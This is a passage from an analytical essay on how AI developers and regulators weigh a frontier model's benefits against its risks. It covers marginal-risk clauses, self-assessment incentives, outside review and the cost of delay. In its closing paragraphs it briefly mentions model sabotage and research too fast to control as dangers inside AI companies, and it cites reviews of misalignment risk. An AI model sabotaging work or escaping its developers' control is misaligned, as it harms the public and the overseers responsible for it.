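The February report describes three kinds of benefit that Anthropic can provide by staying among the leading developers. The company can put extra effort into useful applications such as medicine and education, make safety practices cheap enough for other companies to copy, and inform governments and the public about AI.

The report gives figures for some of its examples. Anthropic gives non-profit organisations discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its tools for searching scientific literature in the previous 28 days. The report gives no figures for others, such as Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, and doesn't estimate the total benefit. It concludes that Anthropic's work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks are low and the company is in a position to do "potentially beneficial" things.

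This is a much broader idea of benefit than ISO 14971's. A pacemaker company has to show that the pacemaker helps patients, and it can't count its donations to charity or its support for better medical laws. Anthropic's determination is mostly about whether the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, so it could justify almost any single model that helps the company stay there. Anthropic writes that it would not preserve its position "at all costs", but it doesn't specify what would make it give that position up.

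*Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by thezvi, lists the benefits in the August report. They include the restricted early release of Claude Mythos Preview, limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, strong safeguards and support for state AI laws. Many of these limit harm from AI, so it is easy to count them twice, once as a reduction in risk and again as a benefit. A hospital that installs the bedside check can report 0.2 injuries instead of 1, but it can't then list the check as a separate benefit. A safeguard is an extra benefit only if it also protects people from another developer's model, for example because a competitor copies it.

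Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) has more figures. People used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, when it used to take up to a day. These are real benefits, but a count of flaws can't be subtracted from a chance of catastrophe. Suppose software companies fix half of the flaws, 1% of those would otherwise have led to an attack, and each attack would have cost $1 million:

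33,000 × 50% × 1% × $1 million = $165 million

Only the 33,000 figure comes from Anthropic, and the total leaves out any attacks by criminals who use similar models to find flaws themselves.

Anthropic has at least attempted some figures for the danger. According to thezvi, the August report treats a 1-in-50 chance per decade as a high estimate for a catastrophe from a new kind of biological weapon, and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Suppose such a catastrophe would kill 7 million people, the reported toll of COVID-19, and that AI accounts for a tenth of the danger:

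7,000,000 × 1/20,000 × 10% = 35 deaths a decade

7,000,000 × 1/50 × 10% = 14,000 deaths a decade

The range is very wide, and thezvi thinks even the high estimate is too low, but it gives some idea of how large the benefits would have to be. If AI speeds up medicine enough to save 100,000 lives a decade, the benefits easily outweigh the dangers on these assumptions. If it saves 1,000, whether they do depends on which estimate is right.

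In February Anthropic wrote that its section on benefits might "become more load-bearing" if the risks rose. That may happen soon. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic announced it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

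### What can OpenAI do if a rival is careless?

OpenAI writes in its 2025 framework that it wants to unlock the benefits of AI, but it does not list benefits among the evidence its Safety Advisory Group uses to judge a release. The group considers what the model can do, how that could lead to severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and the risk from other companies' models. The test works like a fixed limit, although no number is set, so on paper a model that could help cure malaria has to pass the same test as one that is useful only for entertainment.

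The framework does have a clause on marginal risk. A competitor might release a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards than OpenAI has promised. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger, on three conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change
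- its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support this

The fraud example shows why a company would want such a clause. The developer's safeguards held the victims' losses to $60 million a year by keeping most criminals away from its model. If a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards, those criminals can switch to it, and the losses return to $150 million. The safeguards then no longer prevent any losses, but they may still cost money and annoy honest customers. Lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, so it would meet the first condition.

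The third condition sets a minimum that could be very low. If the competitor's safeguards stop 10 attempts out of 100, a developer whose safeguards stop 11 is still more protective. The developer would also have difficulty learning the competitor's figure, since companies rarely publish that kind of evidence. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation may therefore limit the clause more than the three conditions do.

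The clause covers only the danger from other companies' models, so OpenAI can't use it to argue that a model's benefits justify its risks.

### The Code of Practice, NIST and SB 53

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to set criteria for acceptable risk, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Benefits are not part of the procedure. This fits the AI Act's definition of risk, which covers only harm. A company can save some work by comparing its model with another one, but only if that model's risks are acceptable, so it can't justify unacceptable risks by pointing to a competitor that takes them too.

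NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, whose definition of risk allows for good effects, asks organisations to document a system's expected benefits as well as its costs. It also advises them to compare how well a system performs with how well the people it replaces did, though it notes that this is difficult because AI does the same tasks differently. The hospital made this kind of comparison when it set the system's one injury against the three from handwritten orders. Where catastrophic risks are present, NIST recommends stopping development and deployment until people can manage them, however useful the system is. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation chooses its own tolerance for smaller risks.

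In the introduction to SB 53, California's legislature mentioned medicine and wildfire forecasting among the possible benefits of AI. The duties the bill then sets out concern only catastrophic risk, so a developer doesn't have to show that its model is useful. The developer may still weigh benefits privately when deciding what to release.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Like the 1976 toxic-substances act, the bill left unclear whether a very useful product could reasonably be more dangerous than a useless one. The 2016 amendment to the 1976 act settled this for chemicals, but the original New York bill left it to the courts.

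| Text | Do benefits count in the decision? | What can a company compare its model with? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Yes, and each Risk Report must explain how | Competitors' models, with extra analysis and sometimes extra approval |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Not in the listed evidence | Competitors' less protected models, on three conditions |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Models whose risks are already acceptable |
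| NIST's framework | Yes, unless the risk is catastrophic | The people whom the system replaces |
| SB 53 | Not required | Public sources other than foundation models, when deciding which harms count |

### Should a company weigh its own benefits?

The most obvious problem with Anthropic's conclusion that its work passes a cost-benefit test is that the company is judging its own work. In response to the conclusion, thezvi remarks, "They would think that." He accepts that several of the claimed benefits have some merit, but thinks the company can't be objective about them.

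Anthropic now has much more money at stake. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company sold shares to the public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a decision to hold back a model lowered the share price by 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion. *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. This argument is hard to disprove, because anything that makes the company richer also gives it more to spend on safety.

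More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking the day before the sale. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement and publishes the newsletter in which Hiscott and Hendrycks describe it, so the two are not neutral observers.

Manufacturers of medical devices also write their own benefit-risk analyses and have just as much reason to be optimistic. The main difference is that for riskier devices, a regulator or an independent body has to accept the analysis before the device goes on sale, while no outsider has that power over Anthropic's determination.

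Anthropic does ask outsiders to review its risk reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Anthropic could remove only non-public information from METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and METR could tell readers if Anthropic did so. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

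A reviewer who is free to disagree makes the estimate of risk more trustworthy. But Anthropic's list of subjects for reviewers to cover doesn't specifically include benefits, which a company is probably most tempted to exaggerate. An economist or a public-health specialist could examine the claimed benefits.

### Who gets the benefit and who gets hurt?

A patient who is offered a pacemaker can refuse it, and one who accepts takes the risk of infection but also gets the benefit. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, the victims would include people who had never used AI and had no chance to refuse the risk, while much of the model's benefit would have gone to its developer's customers and shareholders.

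Economists often judge a policy by whether the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. This test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, doesn't require the winners to pay anything. The hospital's system passes it even when everyone it injures is a child, because the adults gain more than the children lose.

A society that accepts a danger for its benefits can compensate the people who are harmed. Vaccines protect nearly everyone but very occasionally injure someone, and since 1988 an American programme has used a tax on each dose to compensate people injured by certain vaccines. A similar tax on AI models could compensate victims of ordinary injuries and frauds, but it would be of little use after a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

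The objection doesn't rule out counting benefits. Many people who don't use AI could benefit from a new drug or a safer electricity grid. But a company that reports only total benefits and risks hides who bears the risks. A fixed limit on the risk to any one group would protect people whose share of the risk doesn't show in the totals.

### What happens when every developer cites the others?

Marginal risk can be accurate for each company and misleading for all of them together. In the fraud example, victims lose $50 million a year without AI and $150 million once criminals can freely use a model without safeguards. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models of this kind. If either company withdrew its model, criminals would switch to the other, and the loss would remain at $150 million. Each company can therefore show that its marginal risk is zero:

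Company A: $150 million − $150 million = 0

Company B: $150 million − $150 million = 0

Both together: $150 million − $50 million = $100 million

Both marginal risk estimates of zero are correct, but together the models do $100 million of damage. Anthropic's definition of a marginal risk analysis refers to risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. Company A can't avoid the risk from Company B's model, but a government could require safeguards on both models.

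A company can reasonably reply that if a dangerous ability is already freely available, strict safeguards on one more model may inconvenience doctors and researchers without stopping any criminals. It can also report the absolute risk alongside the marginal one, as Anthropic does, so that readers can see the industry's combined effect.

If a company claims that its model adds almost no danger because criminals could easily switch to a competitor's equally capable model, it can't fairly take full credit for benefits such as cures, because doctors could switch too. In February Anthropic tried to consider only benefits "beyond those of the industry as a whole", which is the right comparison, but it didn't measure them.

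### What does it cost to withhold a useful model?

If the hospital delays its ordering system for a year, two more patients get hurt than if it had gone ahead. Their injuries are easy to overlook because nobody blames a doctor's mistake on the lack of software. Under a rule that counts only injuries the system causes, the delay would count as a success.

Delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose the system might have a hidden fault that would injure 200 patients in one day, and a year of testing would be certain to find it. The testing costs two injuries, so it breaks even when the chance of such a fault is:

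2 ÷ 200 = 1%

If the chance is 5%, the hospital should wait, since it would expect to prevent ten injuries. If it is 0.1%, waiting does more harm than good. The same reasoning favours more caution with catastrophes, because they harm so many people that even a small reduction in their probability can justify a delay. If delaying an AI model by a year led to 10,000 deaths and a disaster would kill 7 million people, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the disaster by more than about 0.14 percentage points. Many of the model's benefits would also still arrive after the delay, though not for people who died during it.

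Anthropic recently gave up some benefits for the sake of safety. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It did so eleven days after the share sale, which is some evidence that it won't always judge the benefits large enough to justify the dangers. The pause covers only new models, so the WHO's Africa office can keep using existing ones for its Ebola reports, which used to take a day. The pause gives up only the good that new models would have done beyond the existing ones.

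A company can also withhold a model from the public and keep using it. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release a stronger internal model called Model 2, but was not broadly slowing development. Keeping a model in-house makes it much harder for a terrorist to misuse. But in its policy, the company treats sabotage by a model and research that moves too fast to control as dangers that arise largely inside AI companies. The public remains exposed to those dangers, while Anthropic's staff get most of the direct benefit.
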